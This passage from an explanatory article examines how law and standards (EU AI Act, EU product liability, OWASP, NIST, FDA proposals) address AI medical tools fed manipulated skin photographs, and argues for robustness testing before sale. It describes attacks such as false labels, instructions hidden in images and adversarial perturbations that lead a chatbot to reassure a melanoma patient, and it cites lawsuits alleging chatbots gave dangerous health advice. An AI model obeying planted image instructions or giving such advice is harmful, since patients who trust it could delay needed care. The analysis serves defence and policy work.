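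The paper also proposes a grid that ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Directive advice is still directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor." Tools for patients may rank higher than the same tools for doctors because patients cannot check the output. On that reasoning, a consumer app that tells the woman to leave her mole alone would need stronger evidence than one that only explains what a melanoma is.

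In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires software makers to follow the state of the art in information security. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more specific and covers high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. These systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A separate paragraph requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings, which would plausibly include poor light and blur.

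The duty to resist third parties may not cover deception by the tool's authorised users. A skin cream seller who plants text in a picture is clearly a third party, but a customer who edits a picture of their own body to get a prescription is an authorised user.

Article 15 does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set their starting date as 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these requirements do not apply directly. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list, with an original starting date of 2 August 2026 that the November proposal would have moved to December 2027. A clinic's tool that sorts emergency patients could therefore have to comply earlier than one that sorts routine skin referrals.

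Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. Its device rules require safe design in general terms. Since June 2025 they have also included stricter duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, but these duties help only if someone connects the harm to the photograph.

### What still applies to a chatbot that is not a device

Consumer protection law covers the claims a company makes, whatever the product's legal category. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, alleging that they lacked evidence for their claims that the apps could assess melanoma risk from phone photographs. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot maker that advertised reliable mole checks, or that said its product resisted tampered images without having tested it. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority does not need to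 go to court before fining companies for misleading consumers.

This kind of law is less useful when a company promises little. If a company openly says its chatbot's answers may be wrong, a regulator has to show that the overall impression was still misleading or that the company's conduct was unfair.

Several lawsuits about chatbots and health are now before US courts. Tanatarova describes a suit that a Florida man filed against OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit. She died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous and inaccurate advice. Iowa's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that the company deceived the public and that its chatbot harms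 children.

These are allegations, and none of the cases, as Tanatarova describes them, depends on a photograph. They are still relevant to victims of altered images because they concern whether a company is responsible for harm that follows from a chatbot's advice. A draft bill in Utah, dated 24 November 2026, would set out who can be liable when medical AI makes an error, including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations.

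Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product for this purpose. Software, including AI software, does count under an EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective.

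Under the directive, a company also cannot reduce what it owes an injured person merely because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. If hidden text in a picture led a defective chatbot to reassure a woman with a melanoma, the chatbot's maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the person who wrote the text. She would still have to prove the defect and its link to her injury. Courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain, but her claim would be much stronger if she had kept the picture and the chatbot's reply.

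The EU AI Act also applies to general chatbots, though less directly. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious large-scale risks, including through adversarial testing, but a developer could meet that requirement without testing any photographs of skin.

### The OWASP list and the NIST classification

Voluntary standards describe image attacks in more detail than most laws do. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection ranked first. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that this entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, a route of attack it calls "mostly undefended".

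OWASP defines prompt injection broadly, as input from a user or an attacker that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This definition therefore covers false labels as well as embedded instructions, and many medical papers use the term the same way.

OWASP based three quarters of its ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on data from 7,714 recorded incidents. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones reach a public database. That may be so, but the count would also be low if few people attempted the attacks or if victims didn't notice them, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.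 Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. For a symptom checker, this is a reason to worry about ordinary wrong answers at least as much as planted ones.

Like the section on defences, OWASP advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary for attacks, but does not rank risks. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It calls an attack on a classifier's input "evasion". For systems that generate text, it separates direct from indirect prompt injection.

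The table matches these texts to the four kinds of problem image. Some matches are interpretations, because none of the three documents uses this classification.

| Kind | Article 15 of the EU AI Act | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading photograph | Errors and inconsistencies in the surroundings | Outside the classification unless someone staged it | Misinformation, if the answer is wrong |
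| False label | Attempt to alter outputs, if a third party added it | Closest to evasion | Prompt injection in the broad sense |
| Embedded instruction | Attempt to alter outputs | Indirect prompt injection, if a third party planted it | Prompt injection |
| Adversarial perturbation | Named explicitly | Evasion | Prompt injection in the broad sense |

Neither document is binding on companies or sets a pass mark. Both can still affect the law over time, because regulators and courts may look to such documents when deciding what a careful maker would have done. According to its own website, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate guide, shaped both the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

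### Should makers have to pass a robustness test before sale?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about how much a maker should have to prove before a product reaches patients.

One argument for compulsory tests is that patients and clinics are poorly placed to run them. A patient cannot tell whether a skin app ignores false labels, and each clinic would have to repeat the same expensive tests. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told FDA that developers should answer for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Zhang and colleagues wanted the weakness they found in their surgical study fixed before hospitals use such models in live operations. A requirement would also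 protect careful companies from competitors who save money by skipping the tests.

Innolitics argues against heavy testing before sale. A study done before launch covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue, which can bankrupt a small maker. Monitoring after sale continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers and has an interest in a lighter process, but FDA also asks in its paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

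In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, warned that poorly calibrated rules could hold back useful tools and discourage investment. It did not oppose rules as such, and it supported the idea of a risk grid.

Monitoring is much better at finding ordinary errors than attacks. Suppose a service receives 300,000 photographs a week, one in 10,000 carries a planted instruction, and doctors review a random 1,000. There would be 30 attacks a week, but the reviewers would see one about every ten weeks and might not recognise it. A patient who is told her mole is harmless is also unlikely to report a problem. By contrast, a test before sale can include hundreds of altered pictures whose correct answers the tester already knows.

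The objection that models change after certification is stronger. A skin app may depend on a model that another company can update without the app maker's involvement, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the product in June. In its paper, FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates. One existing tool is a change control plan, in which FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and the tests they require.

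Much of the expense, however, comes before the first run, when a maker has to collect photographs with biopsy results and pay doctors to settle disputed answers. After that, repeating the test is fairly cheap. The example in the section on testing produced 27,000 answers. If generating and grading each one cost five cents, a full repeat would cost $1,350. If two doctors each spent five minutes on every one of 300 changed answers, that would add 50 hours of work. A maker could run the automated part after every update and call in the doctors only when the results changed.

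The best argument against a fixed official exam is that attackers also change their methods, so the exam would have the same weaknesses as any fixed set of tests. A rule could instead require companies to do a set amount of adaptive testing and publish the results. This would cost more and produce less uniform scores, but it would be harder to game.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a small test for devices whose answers could lead a seriously ill person to stay home. The test would cover false labels and embedded instructions first, since these take little skill and have had large effects in experiments. The maker would repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Lower-risk products could rely more on monitoring. The American Medical Association has called for a broadly similar approach, with oversight based on risk.

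If such a rule applied only to devices, it would still miss the tool the woman is most likely to use, because a general chatbot could answer the same question about the same mole without undergoing the test. It would also give makers of skin apps a reason to drop their medical claims and add a disclaimer. To avoid this, the duty would have to depend on what a product does with a photograph of skin, and it is unclear whether the US FDA could impose such a duty on a general chatbot under its present powers.
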